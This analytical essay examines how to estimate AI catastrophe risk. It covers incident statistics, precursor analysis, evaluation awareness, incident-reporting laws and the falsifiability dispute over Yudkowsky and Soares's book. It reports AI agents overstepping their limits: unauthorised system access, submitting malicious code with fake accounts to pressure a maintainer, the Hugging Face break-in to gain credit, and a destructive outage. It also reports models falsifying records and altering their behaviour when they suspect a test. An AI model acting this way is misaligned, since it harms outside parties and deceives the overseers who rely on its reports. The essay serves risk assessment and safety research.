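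Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth case in transcripts it had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.

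The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 because the larger search included a huge number of transcripts where the failure was hardly possible. An initial scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. To get a useful rate, we should divide by the number of opportunities for the failure, just as air safety statistics leave out hours on the ground. All four cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake, so they are closer to one faulty set-up than to four independent failures.

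At the other extreme, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs at AISI. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. AISI had given the model a hacking problem and internet access, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The figure is a reasonable estimate for those conditions but a very poor one for everyday tasks such as planning a holiday.

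### Extrapolation from small asteroids

Even a perfect count of small failures would not give the chance of a large one. Asteroid scientists can make that step because small and large impacts follow a common pattern. Collisions between asteroids leave many small fragments and few large ones, and the frequency of impacts falls with their energy roughly as a power law:

impacts per year with energy of at least E = A × E^(−b)

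A is the yearly number of impacts of at least one unit of energy, and b determines how quickly larger ones become rare. Satellite records of exploding fireballs suggest a b of about 0.9, which makes impacts about eight times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy. If four impacts a year release at least a kiloton, an impact of at least ten megatons, which is four tenfold steps larger, should happen about once in 1,000 years. A small error in b would change this estimate considerably, to about once in 400 years if b were 0.8 and once in 2,500 if it were 1.

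The method needs a single process that produces events of every size, a physical scale for measuring them and a nearly complete count of the small ones. The process must also change little over the forecast period. Astronomers can check the result against telescope surveys and the craters on the Moon.

Extrapolating from the Observatory's scores in the same way tells us little, because they measure how convincing the evidence is as well as how serious the behaviour was, and the model was instructed to reserve 9 for extremely rare cases. The prototype gave 516 incidents a score of 5, 152 a score of 6 and 29 a score of 7, so each extra point made incidents about four times rarer. If the trend had continued, there would have been about seven incidents at 8 and one or two at 9. There was one at 8, in which an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code, and none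 at 9. Given how the scores were assigned, this shortfall is only weak evidence that serious failures are rarer than we would predict from the small ones.

Small and large failures may have different causes, which a better scale would not fix. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that misunderstood instructions or poor judgement could explain many of the most harmful incidents in their data. For example, an agent might wipe a hard drive because it misread a request to clear a cache. A takeover, by contrast, would need a system that pursued its own aims over a long time and hid them. Such a system might avoid small offences that could give it away, in which case a low number of small incidents would be poor evidence of safety.

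Extrapolation might work for narrower kinds of failure. Amazon's coding tool Kiro caused a 13-hour cloud outage when it deleted a computing environment to rebuild it. That mistake resembles the wiped hard drive on a larger scale. With a full record of such accidents and their costs, an insurer could estimate how often an outage ten times as expensive would occur. The estimate would soon go out of date, because companies keep giving agents access to more important systems.

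### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators use a method that does not need large and small events to follow a common law. They take each small event separately and calculate how likely it was to become a large one. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, does this in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The large event is damage to a reactor's core. The analysis has four steps:

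1. Plant operators report events and faults to the regulator. They filed 165 reports in 2024, as the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records.
2. Analysts discard the reports that clearly had little bearing on safety. In 2024 they discarded 141 and kept 24.
3. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of power, they calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment that failed with it. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.
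4. They generally call the event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000, though the NRC sets a higher bar for some disturbances.

Suppose a plant loses its main cooling and has two backup systems left, one of which fails once in 100 demands and the other once in 50. If they fail independently, both fail once in 5,000 demands, which makes the event a precursor. If they also share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 demands, the probability of core damage rises to about 1.2 in 1,000, and the event becomes a significant precursor. The analyst calculates a conversion chance for this particular event, whereas the nuclear war estimates often had to assume the same chance for every event.

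In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the reactor's emergency cooling, but the operators found other ways to supply water and the core was not damaged. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, lists the fire as one of only three events between 1969 and 2005 with a probability of core damage above one in ten.

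Analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions over those years and found 262 above the threshold of one in a million. The risk was concentrated in very few of them, so the number of reports alone was a poor guide to it. If every event above the threshold had the lowest probability in its band (one in ten for the top three, one in 100 for the next two, and so on), the probabilities would add up to about 0.36 expected cases of core damage, 84% of it from the top three. The 62,743 events below the threshold could together add at most about 0.06.

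Precursor analysis assumes that engineers know which barriers stand between an event and core damage, how often each one fails, and which of them could fail together. Engineers can draw on design documents and decades of maintenance records. They could still overlook a sequence of failures, and one aim of the programme is to check the risk models against what happens in plants.

There is too little data to apply all the steps to AI. During AISI's tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no harm in the real world. A precursor analyst would need to estimate how often maintainers give in to such pressure, how many users would install the code before somebody noticed it, and how often the damage would spread to something vital. Researchers could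 measure the first of these with volunteers, but no records exist for the last. There is also no agreed end state for AI equivalent to core damage in a reactor.

AI also breaks an assumption that engineers rarely need to state, that equipment does not fail on purpose. A capable agent trying to get past several barriers can look for the weakest one and try again after a failure, so failure rates from ordinary use would underestimate how often the barriers fail. The method could still help with a narrowly defined end state, such as a copy of a model's weights leaving an AI company's control. The company could ask how close each incident came to that outcome, list the barriers that remained and have testers attack each one. This would not estimate the chance of extinction, but it would rank incidents better than a count does.

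### Safety tests and models that suspect them

Safety tests are another source of small events. Researchers know how many tests they ran and can repeat them under the same conditions, but a model may notice that it is being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, uses the title term for this ability and warns that some models can adjust their behaviour to look safer or less capable than they are.

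In December 2026 AISI researchers published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), a review of how easily overseers can catch a misbehaving model. They conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the review.

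Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can suspect that it is being tested. Suppose that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that doesn't suspect a test passes 20% of the time. A safe model is then 4.75 times as likely to pass, so a pass should raise someone's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 83%. Now suppose that the dangerous model suspects a test in 96% of runs, and in those runs passes as often as a safe one. It passes 92% of the time overall, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.03, and a pass should raise the same person's confidence only to 51%. Running the test a hundred times would hardly help, because the dangerous model would suspect a test in nearly every run.

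That is close to the worst case, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave the same way. Anthropic's audit looked for cases in which awareness of a test affected a real choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. If the calculation uses 43% instead of 96%, a pass would raise the credence in safety to about 65%. That figure still relies on a guess about how the model acts when it suspects a test. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

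Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the July tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but may disappear there if it came from awareness of the test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to settle such questions, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. Such access lets researchers interfere with the internal signs of suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes.

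Bad behaviour in a test keeps more of its value as evidence, because the model may not have known that nobody would be hurt. In the July incident, Mythos 5 was acting against real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation and found that the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

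Reports from ordinary use avoid part of this problem because no test is taking place. This is one of the main arguments for projects like the Observatory. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues found models that mistook an ordinary conversation for a test and changed their answers as a result.

### What companies must report

Companies hold the denominators for incident rates and most of the incident records, so the quality of outside estimates depends on what companies have to disclose. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, allows 72 hours. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that New York uses essentially the same definition of an incident as California, and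 that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met it.

Most harmless near misses fall outside SB 53. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: a breach of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a risk that the law classes as catastrophic. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their records, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth kind applied. OpenAI could reply that nothing the agents did came close to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage.

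European law is similarly unclear. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is uncertain whether the company had to report the attack at all. Where no clear duty exists, companies choose when to report. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into a public health statistics portal, and then wrote to a general inbox.

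American nuclear rules, by contrast, may require a plant operator to report a backup pump that would not have worked, even if nobody needed it. The regulator's 2013 figures include eleven precursors of this sort, faults that no accident or disturbance had exposed. A law modelled on these rules would require an AI company to report that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, whether or not any agent took advantage of it.

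Aviation also has a confidential channel for individuals, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before anyone else sees the reports. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. This gives people a reason to report harmless errors that their employers would never have known about. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead require companies to report, but managers may not hear of such errors and have little to gain from publicising them.

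A confidential reporting system can reveal unfamiliar hazards, but it measures poorly how common they are because nobody knows what share of people report. Aviation can partly make up for this because airlines and regulators count every commercial flight. For AI, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to publish how many tasks its agents carried out.

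## Can a claim about existential risk be falsified?

Even a complete record of AI incidents would help only if people agreed on how it should look with and without a serious danger. Some critics of the most pessimistic forecasts call them unfalsifiable, meaning that no record could ever count against them. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white" meets this test, because one black swan would refute it. "There is a black swan somewhere" does not, because people who have failed to find one can always look further. The second claim is still true, since black swans live in Australia. Failing Popper's test doesn't make a claim false, because he meant the test to separate science from other kinds of thinking.

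### Why no single outcome refutes a 10% forecast

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 10%. Survival would not refute this, since the forecaster thought survival nine times as likely as extinction. Extinction would not refute it either, because events with a probability of 10% sometimes happen.

Weather forecasters give thousands of probabilities, which can be compared with what happened. If it rained on 300 of the 1,000 days for which a forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain, people would stop trusting the forecaster. But accurate forecasts could still produce this result, so it doesn't strictly refute them. Popper recognized this problem and suggested that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations. His rule works for a thousand days of weather but not for an existential catastrophe, which can happen only once.

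Only forecasts of 0% and 100% rule out an outcome, but that is a poor reason to prefer them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* gives the example of a coin that one person thinks is fair and another thinks will always land heads. If the coin is fair, the next flip has a 50% chance of refuting the second belief, while neither result could refute the first. It would be foolish to conclude from this that every coin is biased. It is convenient for a belief to be easy to refute, but many true beliefs are not.

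### Three complaints behind one word

People who call a theory of AI doom unfalsifiable may mean that it predicts nothing before the catastrophe, that its supporters explain away every result, or that nobody can test it yet. Each of these faults has a different remedy.

If a theory predicts nothing observable before the catastrophe, nobody can test it in time to act. Astronomers who expect an asteroid to hit the Earth can state where it will appear in the sky each night until then, and one wrong position would cast doubt on the forecast. People who are confident of an AI catastrophe should likewise be able to predict something distinctive about the AI systems that precede it. They don't need to predict everything, since a chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without foreseeing any of its moves. But the chess player's confidence rests on many earlier games.

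Explaining away results is a fault in people that can occur with any theory. Supporters of a precise theory can drop its predictions when they fail, and honest supporters of a vague theory can admit that they don't know what to expect. The remedy is to write down beforehand which results would change one's mind.

A theory that nobody can test yet may still be sound. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but no collider found it until 2012. In the meantime the theory was respectable, but certainty about it would have been premature. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar complaint. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares heads. According to the review, the book leaves three questions open, perhaps unavoidably: how hard it is to give an AI the aims its developers intend,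 whether an AI with other aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In November 2025 the three founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, published a much harsher criticism of the book. The argument of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, runs roughly as follows:

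1. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have aims alien to ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.
2. Such a prediction is credible only if it follows from a theory that evidence supports.
3. A theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs, and none about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable".
4. The theory would most naturally lead us to expect AIs that plot to kill people now, but users rarely, if ever, catch them doing so.
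5. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this good behaviour as a product of training, just as they have reinterpreted other unwelcome evidence.
6. Their theory therefore explains events only afterwards, and their method is closer to theology than to science.

There is some tension in this argument. If the theory implies that present AIs should be plotting, it is falsifiable and has done badly. If it implies nothing about present AIs, their good behaviour is no evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the theory did badly on its natural reading and that its supporters then retreated to a vaguer one. That would be a complaint about how Yudkowsky and Soares respond to evidence, but it would not show that the theory is untestable.

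*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by S.K., replies to that essay almost line by line. On the lack of plotting by AI models, S.K. answers that no known model could take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. If so, good behaviour is weak evidence of friendliness, much as a passed safety test is when the model suspects it is being tested. But if behaviour shows so little about a model's aims, pessimists need other grounds for their confidence that those aims are hostile.

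Barnett and colleagues think such suspicion could be used to condemn anyone. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence. Yudkowsky offers a rival comparison in his essay on empiricism, an investment fund that has paid 144% of the original stake to everyone who withdrew their money after two years. Its spokesman dismisses all doubts about the next two years as mere theory. An honest fund would have made those payments, but so would a fraudulent one that used new investors' money to attract more. A careful investor therefore has to ask how often honest funds earn such returns.

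The comparisons differ because a fraudster needs a record of prompt payment, whereas a poisoner doesn't need to bake harmless cookies for years. AI companies train their models to seem friendly, so a model's friendly behaviour is more like the payments than the cookies. But investors know that frauds are fairly common, while nobody has a base rate for hostile AIs. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore shows why good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, but not that hostility is likely.

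### Alien drives, human drives and old predictions

The book's online appendix offers six kinds of evidence that AIs have alien drives, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery by ChatGPT and antisemitic outbursts by xAI's model Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human, and that Hitler was a real person. But people have lied, flattered, cheated and killed throughout history, so almost any bad behaviour would fit a theory of "human drives", which makes it hardly easier to refute than the theory of alien drives it is meant to replace. S.K. suggests a case that fits human drives badly, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it online.

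A commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay objects that an AI could be dangerous without having alien aims, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster. This is reasonable, but it is a different argument from the book's. Anyone who switches from the book's argument to this one when the evidence for alien drives looks weak is doing what Barnett and colleagues complain of.

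Their case is stronger on past predictions. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. Some people credit MIRI with predicting how current models misbehave. Another comment on the repost replies that researchers had seen this kind of misbehaviour before MIRI existed. In 1998, two researchers described a simulated cyclist that rode in circles because they had rewarded it for riding towards a goal but had not penalised it for riding away. If every school of thought makes the same prediction, that prediction cannot support one school over the others.

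In their essay, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, and reward hacking was one of their two examples. That claim was partly tested eight months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get credit for problems they could not solve. The motive was consistent with the essay, and nobody has found a plot to kill people. But an attack on another company by a group of several hundred agents is far worse than any coding trick, and Barnett and colleagues did not say how bad such behaviour would have to become to change their view.

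Researchers can test another part of the dispute without waiting for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution acts only on genes, while AI training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, who will usually come to share the moral views of the surrounding culture. S.K. replies that upbringing often fails, for instance in preventing extramarital sex. A commenter on the repost adds that although developers can adjust every connection, they steer the process with simple measures of success, which they choose largely by trial and error. To find out who is right, researchers can train models towards a chosen aim and check whether it holds in unfamiliar situations.

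*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, a forum post about the essay, accepts that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but denies that they are therefore wrong. It argues that much depends on a person's priors and on whether they give more weight to theory or to observation. That seems right, within limits. An argument that nobody can check might justify a credence of 10% or 30%, but it is hard to see how it could justify the near-certainty in the book's title.

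### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to experience with present systems because they think success with a weak system does not test a strong one. They divide the future into a period before AI is able to kill everyone and a period after. They argue that developers can test their methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed.

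*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses space probes to illustrate the problem. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapour leaked and built up in the feed lines during the eleven-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months in zero gravity. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, so its engineers seemed able to correct mistakes after launch. In 1982 one of their updates accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Developers would face the same difficulty with an AI that resisted correction, because the fault would be in the mechanism they needed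 to repair it.

Barnett and colleagues do not believe there is a sharp line between AIs that people can easily switch off and AIs that could take over the world. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily, yet could not take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them. In their view, developers have already done this by releasing one model after another, from GPT-1 to GPT-5, and fixing the faults that users found.

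Yudkowsky answers that a gradual process can still allow only one try. In 1940 the German army entered France through the Ardennes forest one battalion after another. France had many chances to fight German soldiers, but no time to learn from the first battalion and extend its fortifications before the rest arrived. S.K. makes a related point with a fictional scenario in which a company improves its models step by step and fails to notice when one of them goes wrong.

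Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disputed what its argument is supposed to prove. One quoted an older complaint by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that Yudkowsky "often equivocates" between saying that people must succeed at the first critical try and saying that they cannot learn anything from experiments before it. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that this distorted his question, which had always been whether people could learn enough, not whether they could learn anything. Another reader observed that the disagreement is then about how much of what works on weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, which stories about Mars and the Ardennes cannot show. Having one try also does not by itself make failure likely, since, as someone else noted, Germany had a single try at its invasion and succeeded.

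An example shows how much we could learn from testing weak systems. Suppose that a safety method that would work on a superintelligence has a 99% chance of working on today's models, and that a method that would fail on a superintelligence has a 70% chance of working on them. Someone starts with a credence of 50% that a given method would work on a superintelligence. If it works today, the credence rises to 59%. If it fails today, the credence falls to 3%. Pessimists can therefore consistently treat a failure as much stronger evidence than a success, but they cannot dismiss successes entirely unless they also stop counting failures as evidence.

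The 70% is a guess, but each new generation of models provides some evidence about it. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if methods that worked on one generation regularly failed on the next, and lose some if they kept working through several large jumps in ability. The final jump could still be different, because only then would a hostile model have good reason to expect an attack to succeed.

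### Is "no doom" any easier to test?

Some defenders of the pessimists argue that the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to the opposing claim, because falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will not kill everyone" lead us to expect the same observations until it is too late, they say, then the two are equally untestable. Critics reply that Popper's test applies to one claim at a time and is not symmetric. A comet strike tomorrow would refute "no comet will ever hit the Earth", but a day without one would not refute "a comet will hit the Earth some day".

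The critics are right about Popper's definition. But extinction would leave no one to record the refutation, so it changes which claims anyone can test in practice.

| Claim | What would refute it | Could anyone observe this? |
|---|---|---|
| AI will kill everyone by the end of 2035 | People alive in 2036 | Yes |
| AI will not kill everyone by the end of 2035 | Extinction caused by AI before 2036 | No |
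| AI will kill everyone some day | No period of survival, however long | No |
| AI will never kill everyone | Extinction caused by AI | No |
| AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by the end of 2035 | Neither outcome | No |

A confident prediction of doom with a date is the easiest claim to test. Pessimists who refuse to name a date avoid this test, though they may simply not know the date. Reassuring claims are harder to test than they appear, because nobody would survive to see one fail.

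If being untestable counted against a claim, it would count against both the prediction of doom and its denial, and one of them must be true. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 1% therefore needs a reason for that figure just as much as someone who puts it at 90%. Barnett and colleagues argue for a low figure on the grounds that developers have made cars, planes and electricity much safer by trial and error. That argument uses a base rate, so the dispute is then about whether superintelligent AI belongs in the same reference class as those technologies.

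A prediction can also help decide between some rival views but not others. MIRI's researchers expected very capable AI at a time when many experts doubted that it was possible. The progress since then is evidence against those experts, but not against people who expect AI to become just as capable and turn out to be safe. To gain evidence against this second group, pessimists would need to find a question that will be settled sooner and on which the two sides disagree. A later section describes how forecasters look for such questions.

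### Evidence that can move an estimate both ways

Bayes' rule provides a better test than Popper's for claims that come with a probability. Evidence counts in favour of a claim only if its absence would have counted against it. Before the evidence arrives, the possible later estimates must average out to the present one:

estimate now = (chance of an incident × estimate after one) + (chance of no incident × estimate after none)

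Suppose someone's credence in a serious danger from AI is 10%, or odds of 1:9. A certain kind of incident has a 60% chance of happening this year if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it is not. An incident has a likelihood ratio of 60/30, or 2, so it raises the odds to 2:9 and the credence to about 18%. A year without one has a likelihood ratio of 40/70, which lowers the odds to 4:63 and the credence to about 6%.

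| What happens this year | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| No incident | 40% | 70% | 6% |

The overall chance of an incident is 33%, so the estimate has a 33% chance of ending at 18% and a 67% chance of ending at 6%. The weighted average is 10%, as it should be.

A person who becomes more alarmed at every incident but ignores quiet years will overestimate the danger. Suppose that ten years bring three incidents, the number expected if the danger is not real, and that each year is an independent test with the same probabilities. Counting all ten years, the person's credence should fall from 10% to 1.7%. Counting only the three incidents raises it to 47%. Defining an incident too loosely can lead to a similar mistake. The Loss of Control Observatory logged more than 300 cases in a single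 month, so a month with at least one case was practically certain whether or not a serious danger exists, and its likelihood ratio is about 1. To learn anything from incidents, people have to say beforehand what kind, or how many, would surprise them.

The opposite mistake is to be reassured each time an incident ends harmlessly. A harmless ending can be good news, but it comes after the bad news that the incident happened. Suppose an incident is twice as likely if the danger is real, and would end harmlessly 90% of the time if the danger is real and 99% of the time if it is not. The incident raises the credence in the danger from 10% to 18%, and the harmless ending lowers it only to 17%. To bring the credence back to 10%, a harmless ending would have to be half as likely with a real danger as without one. That may be true of some incidents, particularly those that tested a safeguard severely.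 But a person who feels safer after every incident should be able to explain why, and to name some event short of a catastrophe that would make them feel less safe.

By this standard, neither side of the dispute about the book does very well. Barnett and colleagues imply that they would take notice if users caught AIs plotting to kill everyone, but that evidence might come too late to be useful. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as expecting that AI companies may well control chatbot-induced psychosis with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". If such a fix is equally likely whether or not AIs have alien drives, then its absence is too, and pessimists could not cite continuing cases of psychosis as further evidence for their theory. If they do cite them, a lasting fix should make them somewhat less worried. The problem's appearance might still count in their favour if they had thought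 it more likely than their opponents did.

The method's weakness is that its probabilities are judgements. People can always avoid changing their minds by deciding after an incident that it was just as likely without the danger. Writing both probabilities down in advance makes this harder and lets others object to them before anyone knows which side they will favour.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

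A forecast can also fail because people believed it. In the 1990s, computer experts warned of widespread failures on January 1, 2000, because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and the day passed with only minor trouble. Some people concluded that the experts had prevented a disaster, while others concluded that the "Y2K" problem had never been serious.

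The quiet day could not settle whether the danger had been real. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that it was real, and that a real danger had a 90% chance of causing a disaster if nobody acted. If nobody had acted, a quiet day should have lowered their credence in the danger from 50% to 9%. But if the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing any disaster that was coming, a quiet day was likely whether or not the danger was real, and their credence should fall only to 49%.

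The experts had predicted a disaster if nobody fixed the programs. Engineers could test part of this claim by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing whether its software failed. Some countries that spent comparatively little, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, although both countries benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. Such evidence can partly support the warning, by showing that the fault was real but the predicted consequences were exaggerated.

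The warning about the ozone layer has much better support. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985, before governments had agreed on serious limits, British scientists reported that a large hole was opening over Antarctica each spring. The theory had therefore passed a test while emissions were still high. Countries began to phase out the gases under a treaty signed in 1987, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. People who now say that the hole was a false alarm are looking only at the period after the phase-out began.

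Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can say that the warning prevented it. People who issue a warning should therefore state in advance which measures would avert the danger, so that others can check whether anybody took them. Yudkowsky and Soares do this more clearly than most. They call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until researchers know how to align it. If governments adopt one and humanity survives, that will not show whether Yudkowsky and Soares were right. But if a company builds a superintelligence by something like present methods, without such an agreement, and people are still flourishing decades later, then the claim in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is false, and they could not credit their warning. The claim is therefore falsifiable in Popper's sense, provided that both sides agree beforehand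 on what counts as a superintelligence, although testing it would require building one, which is what the book warns against.

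## Why track records do not show whose estimate is right

No single outcome can refute a forecast of 10%, but people can still check whether the forecaster has been right about other things. Hundreds of accurate forecasts about elections and wars make someone a better guide to extinction than a forecaster with a poor record only if a track record can reveal errors about very rare events, and if skill with elections carries over to events unlike any in the record.

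### Calibration and two scoring rules

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on about 10% of the days they gave a 10% chance of rain. Calibration alone is a low standard. In a town with 100 rainy days a year, a forecaster who says 27% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A scoring rule, which is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

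*Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) sets out the two most common rules. If p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then for one forecast:

Brier score = (o − p)²

logarithmic score = ln p if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

A perfect forecast scores 0 under both rules. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the logarithmic score has no lower limit. Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real credence. Someone whose credence is 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.21 for saying 30%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

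The Brier and logarithmic rules treat extreme forecasts very differently. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* describes two hypothetical people who make a daily forecast of an event that happens on one day in ten. One always says 0% and the other always says 25%. Their average Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the person who thinks the event is impossible wins. Under the logarithmic rule, that person's score falls to minus infinity the first time the event happens and stays there however well they forecast afterward.

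Either rule works only if it is applied to every forecast. Suppose one economist gives a 90% chance of a crash every year for twenty years, another gives 5%, and there is one crash. Anyone who looks only at the year of the crash will think the first economist is an excellent forecaster. Over all twenty years, the first has an average Brier score of 0.77 and the second 0.05. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if people judge forecasters only on the extreme events that happened, even the most skilful are bound to look bad when the events are hard to predict. The press judges forecasters in much this way, so its coverage may favour people who exaggerate their warnings.

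### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose that one forecaster puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%.

| Forecast | Brier score, quiet year | Brier score, catastrophe | Log score, quiet year | Log score, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.0101 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.0010 | −6.9 |

After a quiet year, the second forecaster is ahead by 0.009 on the logarithmic score. The difference between two total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the forecasts, so this lead corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.009. Someone who thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now give the second a credence of 50.2%. Eighty quiet years would raise that credence to 67%.

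To reach a ratio of 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, the quiet has to last for:

ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.990) = 3.00 / 0.00905 ≈ 331 years

The lower forecast also scores better throughout any period without a catastrophe, whether or not it is right. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would be an even chance of no catastrophe for 69 years, and during those quiet years a forecaster who said 0.1% would have a better score than one who said 1%. One catastrophe would outweigh about 250 quiet years, but if it were existential, there might be nobody left to update the scores.

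Since one forecast cannot settle the matter, a fairer test would use many questions about rare events.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that even a very long record would not reveal that a forecaster overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk.

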